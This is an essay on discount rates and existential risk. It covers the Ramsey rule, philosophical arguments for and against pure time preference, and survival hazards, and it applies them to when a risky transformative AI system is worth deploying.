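# Discounting, long-run uncertainty and the risks of transformative technology

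## Discount rates and the choices they affect

Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it comes. Governments discount when they decide whether a railway or flood barrier is worth its price, and economists do so when they compare the cost of cutting emissions now with damage a century away. Discounting also affects the newer question of when to deploy a risky technology. Suppose a company has built an AI system that would make the economy grow several times faster but carries some chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The company can deploy the system now and accept the risk, or it can delay the benefits for everyone while safety work reduces the risk.

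Developers already face small versions of this choice. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting AI systems to behave in line with human values and intent). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will run longer if safety progress by January falls short. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Whether six weeks is too long or far too short depends on how much the delay lowers the risk and on the value of the future at risk, which the discount rate affects.

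### Discounting welfare and discounting money

Discounting can apply to welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, or to consumption, meaning goods and services measured in money. Much confusion comes from mixing up the two. The rate of pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which welfare loses weight only because it comes later. The consumption discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which consumption loses weight. It is usually higher than ρ because people in the future will probably be richer, and an extra dollar benefits a rich person less than a poor one.

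To connect the two, economists imagine a social planner, a single decision-maker who chooses policy to maximise everyone's expected welfare. In the standard version, which Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, sets out, the planner adds up welfare over all people and all times:

V = ∫ e^(−ρt) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

Here N(t) is the number of people alive at time t, c(t) is consumption per person, and u(c) is the welfare a person gets from it. The factor e^(−ρt) is the weight on welfare at time t.

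Most of the literature uses the form u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with the logarithm of c as the second term when γ is 1. The curvature of utility, γ, measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. An extra unit adds c^(−γ) to welfare, so doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. If γ is above 1, welfare per year never exceeds ū, however rich people become.

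Now let the planner give up k units of consumption today for one more unit at time t. The sacrifice costs k · u′(c₀) in welfare, where u′ is the value of an extra unit. The gain, seen from today, is e^(−ρt) · u′(c(t)). The planner breaks even when

k = e^(−ρt) · u′(c(t)) / u′(c₀)

If consumption grows at a steady rate g, it stands at c₀e^(gt) by time t, and the ratio of the two marginal values is e^(−γgt). So k = e^(−(ρ + γg)t), and the value today of a unit of future consumption falls each year at the rate

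r = ρ + γg

This is the Ramsey rule. It is named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, although his 1928 paper on saving does not contain it, as Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. Under the rule, future goods count for less because welfare itself counts for less with time (ρ), and because people will be richer (g) and so get less out of each extra unit (γ).

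Small disagreements about the inputs have large effects. In the climate change debate, the economist Nicholas Stern's figures gave a consumption discount rate of 1.4%, while William Nordhaus's gave 5%. According to Greaves, that difference explains nearly all of their dispute over how much mitigation is worth its cost. A dollar of damage a hundred years away counts for about 25 cents today at Stern's rate and less than one cent at Nordhaus's.

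### The rule at ordinary growth and at AI-driven growth

With ρ = 1% and γ = 2, the values Nordhaus used, 2% growth gives r = 1% + 2 × 2% = 5%. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, r would be 1% + 2 × 10% = 21%. The economist Charles Jones uses the 10% rate for a very successful AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and contrasts it with the 2% a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years.

A discount rate of 21% does not justify ignoring the future. The reason is easiest to see by comparing the value of a dollar and a year of life over time, which requires a price for life. The usual one is the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. Jones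 uses roughly that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or some six times average consumption of $40,000. With γ = 2 and death counted as zero, the welfare of a year lived today is then 6 units and the ceiling ū is 7.

Twenty years on, the two growth rates lead to the following values (with a year of life today at exactly six times consumption, or $240,000):

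| After 20 years | 2% growth, r = 5% | 10% growth, r = 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person, against today | 1.5 times | 7.4 times |
| Value today of a dollar received then | 37 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Weight today of a unit of welfare then | 82% | 82% |
| Price of a year of life, in dollars of that time | $563,000 | $15 million |
| Value today of that year of life | $207,000 | $225,000 |

The dollar has lost nearly all its value in the fast-growth case because its owner already has 7.4 times as much as people today, and at γ = 2 that makes an extra dollar worth about one fifty-fifth of what it was. The year of life has lost almost nothing. People so rich would give up far more money to go on living, and the rise in the price of life offsets the heavy discount on money. The weight on welfare, e^(−ρt), does not contain g at all. (The last row is slightly higher under fast growth only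 because a year lived in greater comfort is itself a little better.)

The British government already makes this separation. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets a discount rate of 3.5% for ordinary costs and benefits in the first 30 years, but 1.5% for effects on health and life. The two-point difference is the term γg, which the Treasury leaves out of the health rate because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise. An independent review that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), recommends abolishing the separate health rate. It would convert health effects into money in each period, then discount them like everything else. If the money value of health grows by 2% a year, as it does in the current guidance, the result barely changes, because the two methods are the same calculation with the growth term in a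 different place. Holding the money value of a life fixed at today's level and discounting it at r would undervalue future lives, and at AI-driven growth rates the error would be enormous.

The 21% figure also calls for some caution. Freeman and Groom warn against reading the Ramsey rule as an accounting identity, and they recommend a γ of 1.25 for Britain. With ρ at 1% and growth at 10%, that would lower r to 13.5%. More importantly here, r can only be used to value small changes, because the derivation above moved one unit of consumption along a path that otherwise stayed the same. Extinction would end that path, so to judge a risk of extinction, the planner has to return to V and compare total expected welfare under each choice, as Jones does. That comparison uses ρ and γ directly, but not r.

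### Why later benefits might count for less

On its own, ρ has little effect over a few years but a large one over centuries. At 1% a year, welfare 100 years from now gets about 37% of the weight of the same welfare today, and at 3% it gets about 5%. After 500 years, even the 1% rate leaves less than 1% of the original weight, so a planner using it would care very little whether civilisation lasted a thousand years or a million.

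Broughel (2017), in *The Social Discount Rate*, lists time preference, the diminishing value of extra consumption, the opportunity cost of capital and risk aversion as reasons for discounting. Only time preference is a reason for ρ. The diminishing value of extra consumption is a reason to discount goods if later people will be richer, and the term γg already covers it. If growth stopped, this reason would disappear, and if later generations were poorer, it would make future goods worth more than present ones.

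The return on capital shows what the money could earn elsewhere. If a safety project returns 3% and another investment returns 6%, the second will leave the future better off, whatever anyone believes about the importance of later welfare. Greaves distinguishes this comparison from the one made by the Ramsey rule, which tests whether a project is better than consuming the money now. The return on capital tests whether the project is better than investing the money elsewhere. The two tests would agree in an economy that saved exactly the right amount, but real economies may not do so, and a project can then pass the first test and fail the second. The comparison with other investments is incomplete when the risk is extinction, because a fund that grows at 6% can't compensate for the loss if nobody is left to draw on it.

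The chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy a future benefit is a reason to discount it, just as an uncertain payment is worth less than a sure one. Even a planner with no preference for the present would accept this discount, because it reflects only probability. Pure time preference means counting welfare for less simply because it comes later, apart from any effect of wealth, investment returns or risk. Whether its rate should be anything other than zero is a disputed ethical question.

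Published rates often combine these reasons. HM Treasury uses the symbol ρ for a rate of 1.5%, of which 0.5% is pure time preference and 1% is an allowance for catastrophic risk. Stern's 0.1% appears in tables as a rate of pure time preference, but Beard and Kaczmarek note that it consists entirely of an assumed yearly risk of extinction. It would be a mistake to read either number as a measure of how little its users care about later people.

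### Survival, and whose welfare counts

A hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard of extinction, the probability that humanity survives T years is e^(−hT). At 1% a year for 40 years, that probability is about 67%, so a small yearly risk adds up to about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If switching on a new system instead carries a one-time probability p of catastrophe, the chance of survival is 1 − p, and the risk does not continue afterward. Jones builds a separate model for each kind of risk. A yearly hazard gives the planner a reason to stop early, while a one-time risk leaves a single decision about whether to accept it.

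Extinction also raises the question of how to value people who might never exist. The standard planner takes the number of future people as given. This is reasonable for a railway, which has little effect on that number, but extinction would reduce it to zero. On the impersonal view, the loss includes the welfare of everyone who would otherwise have lived. On the person-affecting view, we should judge an act by its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so people who never come into being lose nothing. Many positions lie between the two, such as counting possible people at less than full weight.

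Beard and Kaczmarek consider the strictest person-affecting position, which holds that only people now alive matter. On this view, future welfare should be discounted at the rate at which those people die, and they cite general mortality of about 0.8% a year in 2021. That rate is reasonable for the very near future but much too low over a century, because it describes a population that births keep replenishing. A constant 0.8% would leave 45% of today's people alive in 100 years, but the true share will be close to zero. A planner who holds this view therefore has a short horizon even if ρ is zero.

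The same division explains an oddity in the economic models. Jones observes that the planner in them treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction, because each person faces the same risk of dying either way. Many people feel strongly that the risk of extinction is worse. The impersonal view supports this feeling, because there would still be descendants if 10% of the population died.

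### What the planner has to decide

Economists have used these pieces to answer four questions about a dangerous technology. The first is whether to accept some chance of catastrophe in exchange for a richer world, or keep the world as it is. The answer depends heavily on γ, because a ceiling on welfare limits what any amount of growth can add.

The discount rate also affects when to deploy. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, find a common rule behind such decisions in biology, economics and machine learning, which is to wait until the reward's growth rate falls to the discount rate. For AI, safety work makes the reward grow by making a good outcome more likely. A small example with invented risks shows how ρ can determine the decision. Suppose deployment lifts everyone at once from 6 units of welfare a year to the ceiling of 7, welfare stays at 6 without it, and the population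 is constant. Suppose also that the risk p is 4% today and will be 1% after ten years of safety work. A permanent constant flow of welfare w is worth w/ρ. At ρ = 1%, deploying now has an expected value of 0.96 × 700 = 672 per person, while ten more years at 6 followed by a 99% chance of 7 for ever is worth 684, so the planner waits. At ρ = 3%, the totals are 224 and 223, so the planner narrowly prefers to deploy now. The break-even rate is about 2.5%.

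Beard and Kaczmarek argue that pure time preference only slightly weakens the case for reducing existential risk. This is plausible when the alternative is doing nothing for the future, because extinction soon would also destroy near-term welfare, which a modest ρ cannot discount away. It is less convincing when the choice is between dates. Both options in the example protect most of the future, people alive now benefit from the earlier date, and raising ρ from 1% to 3% cuts the value of what is at risk by two thirds.

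How fast to progress is a separate decision from whether and when to do so, because speed can raise or lower risk. Faster progress brings new dangers sooner, but it may also shorten the time a civilisation is exposed to old ones. The last decision is how much to spend on making the technology safer. The spending is in today's dollars, and the benefit is a lower p or a lower h. The planner needs the value of a statistical life to compare the two, and needs both ρ and a view about possible people to decide how much of the future to count for each life saved.

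## Should welfare count for less because it comes later?

Measurements of growth, risk or investment returns cannot settle the rate of pure time preference, ρ. Most philosophers have thought it should be zero. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) quotes Toby Ord, who writes on existential risk, calling them "nearly unanimous", and then defends the opposite view. Economists are more divided, and several of their reasons for a positive rate don't assume that later people matter less.

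### The case for zero

The argument for a zero discount rate on welfare is that a planner choosing on behalf of everyone may give two people's welfare different weights only if the people differ in a way that matters morally. Need or desert might be such a difference, but date of birth is not. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from a universal point of view, the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. If he was right, equal gains in welfare should get equal weight whenever they occur.

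Sidgwick was a utilitarian, but the argument does not depend on utilitarianism. In *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, Mogensen quotes John Rawls, utilitarianism's most prominent critic in the last century, and Simon Caney, who also rejects it. Both deny that when a person lives affects their claims on others.

Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, accepts risk, rising wealth and the return on capital as reasons to give some future effects less weight. He denies that they are reasons to discount for time itself, because they correlate only roughly with time, and a planner who uses time as a stand-in for them will get some cases wrong. One of his examples is a policy that causes genetic deformities. If the government will pay each victim a fixed sum, a deformity in twenty years costs it less today than one next year, because it can set aside a smaller amount and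 let it grow. But if nobody can identify the victims to pay them, the saving disappears, and a planner who had built it into a yearly discount rate would still give the later deformity less weight, without justification. Parfit repeated the argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and in a 1992 paper with the economist Tyler Cowen.

Many people still feel that the distant future matters less, and supporters of a zero rate of pure time preference explain this feeling as an error. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed "the weakness of the imagination". The economist Arthur Pigou blamed a defective "telescopic faculty". This explanation works best for people's own lives. Lloyd cites experiments in which people imagined a future pleasure or pain as milder than the same event in the present. It works less well for strangers, since few people picture 5,000 strangers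 today more vividly than 6,000 strangers seventy years from now. Ramsey may also have been less firm than his phrase "ethically indefensible" suggests. Beard and Kaczmarek point to another text in which he wrote that he applied perspective to time as well as space, and that the eventual cooling of the world had a present value of "almost nothing".

The assumption most open to challenge is that the planner must speak impartially for everyone who will ever live. Mogensen points out that a husband can care more about his wife than about anyone else without believing that she has a higher moral status. A generation might care more about its own children in the same way. This partiality is compatible with Caney's argument, which rules out giving later people a lower moral status.

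### One death now against many later

It helps to hold everything fixed except the date. Suppose a government can prevent either one death today or N deaths in T years. All the people concerned would go on to live equally good lives, and the later ones are certain to exist. With a steady rate, the planner is indifferent when N = e^(ρT), which gives these numbers of later deaths for one death today:

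| Pure time preference | In 100 years | In 500 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 12 | 148 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 1.5% | 4.5 | 1,800 | 3.3 million |

Discounting welfare at even 1.5% a year might seem mild over a century. But over a thousand years, a planner using that rate would let three million people die then to save one now. At 1%, one death today outweighs a billion deaths about 2,100 years from now. Lloyd wants to defend time preference, but finds such results extremely implausible and so gives up the constant rate.

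A planner in 1600 who discounted welfare at 1.5% a year would have chosen to prevent one death that year over about 600 deaths in 2026. People alive today would probably find that unfair, and they have no better claim than people in 1600 had to have their welfare count the most.

### Would a zero rate demand too much saving?

Economists often object that ρ = 0 would require too much sacrifice from people alive now. Tjalling Koopmans worried about this in the 1960s, and Kenneth Arrow later gave the objection its best-known form. He imagined an investment, open only to the first generation, that yields a small return for ever. Each unit the first generation gives up reduces its welfare by a finite amount, while infinitely many later generations gain, so almost any sacrifice short of its whole income would be worthwhile. Arrow called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain". Mogensen reports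 Arrow's estimate that, without time preference, the best saving rate is at least two thirds of income.

A simple economy shows where such a figure could come from. Let all output come from capital, which earns a constant return R of 5% a year. Saving is at its best level when the return on capital equals the consumption discount rate, so R = ρ + γg, and consumption grows at g = (R − ρ)/γ. Capital has to grow at the same pace. A stock K yields RK a year, of which people must reinvest gK, so the best share of income to save is

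s = g/R = (R − ρ)/(γR)

With ρ = 0 this is simply 1/γ, whatever the return.

| Curvature γ | Saving at ρ = 0 | Saving at ρ = 1% | Saving at ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 53% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 27% | 13% |

The top left entry has no best plan, because people who save everything never consume. Arrow's saving rate of two thirds corresponds to γ = 1.5 in this economy. Raising γ from 1.5 to 3 halves that rate, which is a bigger cut than a ρ of 1% makes.

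A high γ has awkward consequences because it applies to rich and poor people living today as well as to different generations. At γ = 3, a person with a fifth of someone else's income gets 5³ = 125 times as much welfare from an extra dollar, so a transfer from the richer person would be worth making even if 99% of the money were lost. Even γ = 2 would justify a loss of up to 96%. Nordhaus had suggested a relatively high γ for comparing generations, and Stern and his colleague Chris Taylor objected by asking whether he also wanted huge transfers from rich to poor now.

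The assumption about capital matters at least as much as γ. In most growth models the return on capital falls as people accumulate more of it, and technical progress raises incomes however much they save. If capital earns a third of national income and technical progress drives growth, the best long-run saving rate at ρ = 0 is (1/3)/γ, leaving aside depreciation and population growth. That is about 17% at γ = 2, which is hardly a crushing sacrifice. (If machines could do nearly all work, the economy would look more like the simple one above, because extra capital would no longer run short of workers.)

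The remaining case is Arrow's special investment, where the return never falls and the gains never end. Parfit replies that people who find the sacrifice excessive believe that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount, not that later benefits matter less. A planner can put that limit into the decision directly. A discount rate is a bad substitute, as Parfit shows with a choice between preventing a minor catastrophe soon and preventing a major one later at the same cost. Both options require the same sacrifice, yet a planner who discounts may choose to prevent the minor catastrophe.

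Beard and Kaczmarek answer that such a choice hardly ever arises. More often, only people now alive can stop the nearer catastrophe, while later generations will have some chance of stopping the later one. That is a good reason to deal with the nearer danger first, but it depends on who can help, so a planner with ρ = 0 would accept it too.

### Endless futures

If the future has no end, undiscounted welfare can add up to infinity, and then many very different futures have the same total. Ramsey avoided this by adding up how far each year's welfare falls short of a ceiling. The sum stays finite if welfare approaches the ceiling fast enough, as it does in the simple economy above when γ is greater than 1. But his method can't compare all endless futures, and Koopmans and Peter Diamond showed how hard it is to find one that can.

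In 1960, Koopmans showed that a planner can end up discounting later welfare without assuming any preference for earlier welfare. He began with conditions that look harmless: small changes in welfare should never cause jumps in the ranking of futures, making a generation better off should matter, and years in which two futures are identical should not affect the comparison. He also assumed stationarity, which means that if two futures begin with the same first year, deleting that year and moving everything else forward should not change which is better. A ranking that meets the strong form of all these conditions adds up welfare discounted at a constant, positive rate.

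Diamond's result, from 1965, concerns equal treatment directly. He showed that no complete ranking of endless streams of welfare can satisfy all of the following:

- Equal treatment: if two generations swap welfare levels, the stream is exactly as good as before.
- The Pareto condition: if one generation gains and nobody loses, the stream is better.
- Continuity: if streams that are all exactly as good as some stream y come closer and closer to x, then x is as good as y.

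An example shows the conflict. Let welfare run from 0 to 1, and let x be a stream in which every fraction in that range occurs somewhere. Let y be the same stream, except that one generation rises from 0 to 1. By the Pareto condition, y is better than x. Now suppose we start from x again and raise that same generation by only 0.01, along with one generation at 0.01, one at 0.02, and so on up to 0.99, each also by 0.01. These hundred generations now have the levels 0.01 to 1, the same levels as in y but in a different order. By equal treatment, the altered stream is as good as y, although no generation has gained more than 0.01. With smaller steps, such as a thousandth or a millionth, the altered stream can be made arbitrarily close to x and still be as good as y. Continuity then makes x itself as good as y, which contradicts the Pareto condition.

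Supporters of a zero discount rate on welfare have to give up some other condition, such as continuity or completeness. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings exist if continuity is dropped, though later work showed that nobody can write one down explicitly. Another option is to accept an incomplete ranking, such as the overtaking criterion, under which one stream of welfare is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This criterion can't rank two streams whose running totals trade places forever. It can still compare extinction with survival, at least when the outcomes are certain, because a stream of worthwhile lives that continues will always overtake the same stream cut short.

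These results support discounting less than they first appear to. Discounting satisfies Diamond's other conditions only by giving up equal treatment, which is the point in dispute. Any positive ρ removes the conflict, even one millionth of a percent, so the theorems don't justify the particular rates that economists use. And if humanity faces some risk of extinction in every period, expected welfare can be finite even at ρ = 0.

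### Favouring people close to us

Mogensen defends time preference by appealing to family ties. Most people think parents may favour their children and, to a slightly lesser degree, their grandchildren. Mogensen argues that people alive today may likewise give each later generation less weight, because it is more distantly related to them. He calls this discounting for kinship. In his argument, time matters only as a rough measure of how distantly people are related.

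Parfit had already considered this idea and objected that the discount should level off. He thought effects on our children should perhaps concern us more than effects on our grandchildren, but found it hard to see why the fifth generation should concern us more than the sixth. Mogensen agrees that the rate must fall. He argues that kinship adds to the concern people owe any stranger, and that only this addition fades over time, so a descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. At a steady discount rate of 1.5%, compounded once a year, one of us would count for as much as 1,710 people living 500 years from now, and therefore for more than 1,710 strangers alive today. Mogensen considers that excessive clan loyalty, and thinks the weight should plausibly never fall below 1/500.

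This is far from a steady yearly discount rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the additional concern halves every 30 years and the weight levels off at 1/500. Welfare in 100 years then gets about 10% of the weight of present welfare. The weight falls to 0.3% in 300 years and 0.2% in 500 years, and stays there. The yearly discount rate starts at 2.3%, drops to about 0.8% after 300 years, and is close to zero after 500.

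A falling rate can lead planners at different dates to rank the same options differently. With these weights, today's planner would rather save three people 330 years from now than two people 300 years from now, but a planner in 300 years' time, using the same weights, would save the two. The philosopher John Broome regards such foreseeable reversals as a failure of rational agency. Mogensen replies that the planners represent different people with different families, so they can disagree without either being inconsistent. This is a convincing defence of their rationality, but it means that people today would have a reason to restrict their successors' choices.

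Kinship also seems to cover too few people. Someone in Norway comparing poor people in Bangladesh now with poor people there in a century has no closer tie to either group. Mogensen responds by asking what all living people should do together, since every future person is their descendant. He mentions climate change and risks from artificial intelligence as problems that call for this standpoint. His response depends on whether humanity as a whole can have reasons of partiality that its members lack, which he leaves open. He keeps the floor of 1/500 either way, arguing that it would be arbitrary if people could discount more steeply merely because no unrelated humans live on another planet.

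Lloyd makes a bolder claim, that nearness in time strengthens the duty to save people even without any family tie. His main case is a woman shut in a bunker who can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many people he has asked would disarm the first. A constant rate of time preference (ρ) of just 0.26% a year would be enough to favour that choice.

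Lloyd explains the intuition by pointing to the events that people can still affect. The woman and the people in the first town share nearly all of these events, but many will be over by the time the people in the second town have to make choices. He suggests that this shared burden creates a special obligation, as friendship does. Beard and Kaczmarek are not persuaded. They argue that if people alive today had owned slaves, they would share a duty to pay reparations that no later generation could share, yet nobody would think this possible guilt gave them stronger duties to one another.

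Beard and Kaczmarek defend discounting by arguing that people can help those who come after them but not those who came before. They imagine miners trapped in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that people can pass through only from A to B. Injured miners in B can get help from both shafts, but those in A depend on the people already there. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that a miner in A should care more about the injured in A, so that everyone receives a fair share of care. Present people are like the miners in A, and future people are like those in B. The argument is attractive for ordinary future problems that later people can help to solve, such as poverty in the year 2200. It gives no reason to discount the loss from extinction, because no later people would exist to help.

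### Public preferences and expert surveys

Some economists prefer to derive ρ from people's choices rather than from moral argument. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) describe market prices and the ethics of comparing generations as the two dominant approaches to social discount rates. In the climate dispute, Stern argued from ethics and set ρ at 0.1% a year, solely to account for extinction risk, while Nordhaus relied on observed returns. Nordhaus accused Stern of adopting "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner", though Mogensen notes that Nordhaus's own climate model also maximises a single welfare function for the whole world.

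*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives consumption discount rates of 1.4% for Stern and 4.5% for Nordhaus, though other accounts give Nordhaus 5%. Mogensen gives Nordhaus a ρ of 1.5%. On those figures, the difference in pure time preference (ρ) explains 1.4 points of the 3.1-point gap, and the difference in the growth term γg explains the other 1.7. Agreement on ρ alone would therefore have left more than half of the gap.

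Interest rates are poor evidence about ρ between generations, because they also depend on growth and risk, and because people not yet born take no part in the market. The impatience they do reveal is mostly about people's own lives, where there is more reason to respect it. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) gives the example of a basketball fan who badly wants the New York Knicks to win the title in 2022 and would not be satisfied with 2030. A theory that values satisfying preferences has to count the fan's preference, even if it is irrational, but no single person holds such a preference about lives 500 years apart.

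Voters could prefer policies that favour the present. Parfit separates the question of whether they would be right from whether a government should override them. Someone who believes in democracy may think the government should follow that preference and still believe the voters are morally mistaken.

The public's preferences are hard to determine. Lloyd reviews a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick in which 64% of respondents judged a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years to be equally bad. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match 100 lives saved this year, the median answer was 324, which corresponds to a ρ of about 1.2%. Frederick warned that asking the question this way may lead people to think future lives should count for less.

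Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 academics who had published on discounting. They asked each to imagine advising an international organisation on projects that affect several generations, and to give single worldwide averages over more than 100 years. The questions covered growth, ρ, γ, the risk-free interest rate, and how much weight to put on justice toward future generations versus forecasts of returns. Respondents also recommended a discount rate and gave the range they would accept.

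The median recommendation for the consumption discount rate was 2% and the mean 2.3%, with answers ranging from 0 to 10%. More than three quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable. For ρ, the most common answer was zero, the median 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. Drupp and colleagues therefore dispute the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's claim that there is a broad consensus for a ρ of zero or nearly zero. They also found that most experts did not follow the simple Ramsey rule. The r calculated from an expert's own figures for ρ, γ and growth often differed widely from the rate that expert recommended.

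The answers on ρ are harder to interpret than they look. Respondents had to give one number, so anyone who thought the rate should fall over time could say so only in the comments. Some may also have included extinction risk in their number, as Stern does.

Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put similar questions to philosophers. The sample was only 29 experts on discounting, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. As a group they strongly supported a consumption discount rate of 2%, the same rate as most economists. Most philosophers reject pure time preference, but a 2% rate doesn't require it. With 2% growth, ρ = 0 and γ = 1 give 2%, and so do ρ = 1% and γ = 0.5. Two planners using these different sets of values would agree about a flood barrier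 but disagree sharply about extinction, because only the first gives full weight to welfare centuries from now.

### What these positions mean for extinction

To compare the remaining positions, suppose that population and welfare per person stay at today's levels for as long as humanity lasts, and that the loss of possible future people counts in full. The table gives the value of preventing immediate extinction, measured in years of the world's present welfare. The last row uses the invented kinship weights from above.

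| Position | Humanity would last 1,000 years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Steady ρ of 0.5% | 199 | 200 | 200 |
| Steady ρ of 1% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Kinship, with a floor of 1/500 | 45 | 243 | 2,043 |

At ρ = 0, the value of preventing extinction depends almost entirely on how long humanity would otherwise last. If the future is a million years long, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a thousand is worth 1,000 years of present welfare. Someone who accepts Parfit's limit on sacrifice can refuse to give up anything close to that much. But the limit does not lower the value of the future, so if two policies require the same sacrifice from the present generation, the one that does more to prevent extinction is still far better.

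At a steady 1%, the same one-in-a-thousand reduction is worth about five weeks of the world's welfare for all three lengths of future. That is still enormous by the standards of ordinary public spending, which supports Beard and Kaczmarek's view that the case for preventing extinction remains strong even with time preference. They add that time preference does much more to weaken the rival argument for settling the stars sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described how much welfare humanity loses with each year of delay. Nearly all of that welfare lies so far ahead that discounting at a steady rate removes it, along with any reason to accept large risks to get there faster.

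If humanity has only a thousand years left, kinship discounting can give the future less weight than a steady 1% rate does. Over a million years, the floor matters most, and the future gets about twenty times as much weight as at 1%, so the exact height of the floor becomes important. Lloyd considers a donor with $3,500, which could save about one life through a malaria charity. At the cheapest published estimate for work against extinction from biotechnology, $0.10 for each year of life, the same money would add about 500 future lives in expectation. The malaria charity is the better choice if the weight on the distant future is clearly below 1/500. Lloyd finds a weight that low plausible, while Mogensen would go no lower than 1/500. The cost estimate matters just as much, since estimates run up to $100 for each year of life, and at that price the malaria charity is the better choice even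 at ρ = 0.

Lloyd also grants, for the sake of argument, that bringing a person into existence matters as much as saving a life. Without that assumption, the case for preventing extinction is weaker at every value of ρ. We may be able to use kinship to decide how much weight to give our descendants if they exist, but not whether they lose anything by never existing.

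## Uncertain survival and uncertain discount rates

Even a planner with ρ = 0 has to discount later welfare for the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy it. That discount depends on the hazard rate of extinction, which nobody knows precisely and which policy can change.

### A hazard as a discount rate

Suppose the extinction hazard h is constant. Multiplying each year's welfare by the chance of surviving until then, e^(−ht), and counting nothing after extinction, turns the planner's total into

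E[V] = ∫ e^(−(ρ + h)t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

The hazard h adds to pure time preference ρ, so the consumption discount rate becomes r = ρ + h + γg. A planner with ρ = 0 and h = 1% would choose the same railway as one who has ρ = 1% and expects humanity to last for ever.

Adding up the survival probabilities for all future years gives the expected length of the future, which is 1/h. A hazard of 1% a year means an expected future of 100 years, and Stern's 0.1% means 1,000. Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Spread evenly over a century, that is about 0.18% a year. If that rate never changed, humanity could expect about 550 more years.

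Including a fixed h in the discount rate assumes that the planner cannot change the risk, but planners are often deciding whether to reduce it. Suppose a safety programme would permanently cut h from 1% to 0.1% a year. With ρ = 0 and constant welfare, it lengthens the expected future from 100 years to 1,000, a gain of 900. An analyst who discounts the extra years at the old 1% hazard gets a gain of only 41 years, because the calculation still applies that hazard after the programme has reduced it. The 41-year figure would be correct for a planner with ρ = 1%.

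*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) lets the hazard change over time. The probability of surviving to any date is then e raised to minus the cumulative risk, which is the sum of the hazard over all the years until then. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if this sum stays finite. If the hazard starts at 0.2% a year and halves every 50 years, the sum is about 0.14 and humanity has an 87% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. At a constant 0.2%, the chance of lasting even 5,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. A decline can also be too slow. If the hazard falls from 1% now to 0.5% in 100 years and 0.1% in 900, and continues in that pattern, the sum still grows without limit and extinction is eventually certain.

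Natural dangers contribute little to the total hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on the record of past natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals, that the combined hazard from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. Most of the hazard in estimates like Ord's therefore comes from human activity, so human decisions could lower it.

### What it is worth to lower the risk this century

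It seems obvious that the more danger humanity is in, the more valuable it is to reduce that danger. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this is often false. He starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human life has the same value v, and in every century humanity faces the same probability p of extinction. If a century counts only when humanity gets through it, the expected value of the future is

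W = v(1 − p) + v(1 − p)² + … = v(1 − p)/p

Now suppose that some action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later risk. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fp. Survivors gain this century's v plus a future that is worth W again, and these add up to v/p. The action is therefore worth

fp × v/p = fv

The result does not depend on the level of risk, p. When p is high, the action reduces the chance of extinction by more, but the people it saves will probably not survive long, and these two effects cancel exactly.

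| Risk in every century | Value of surviving this century | Halving this century's risk | Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5v | 0.5v | 0.005v |
| 2% | 50v | 0.5v | 0.05v |
| 0.2% | 500v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

In the last column, a risk reduction of a given size is worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2% than when it is 20%. This counts further against the view that high risk strengthens the case for action.

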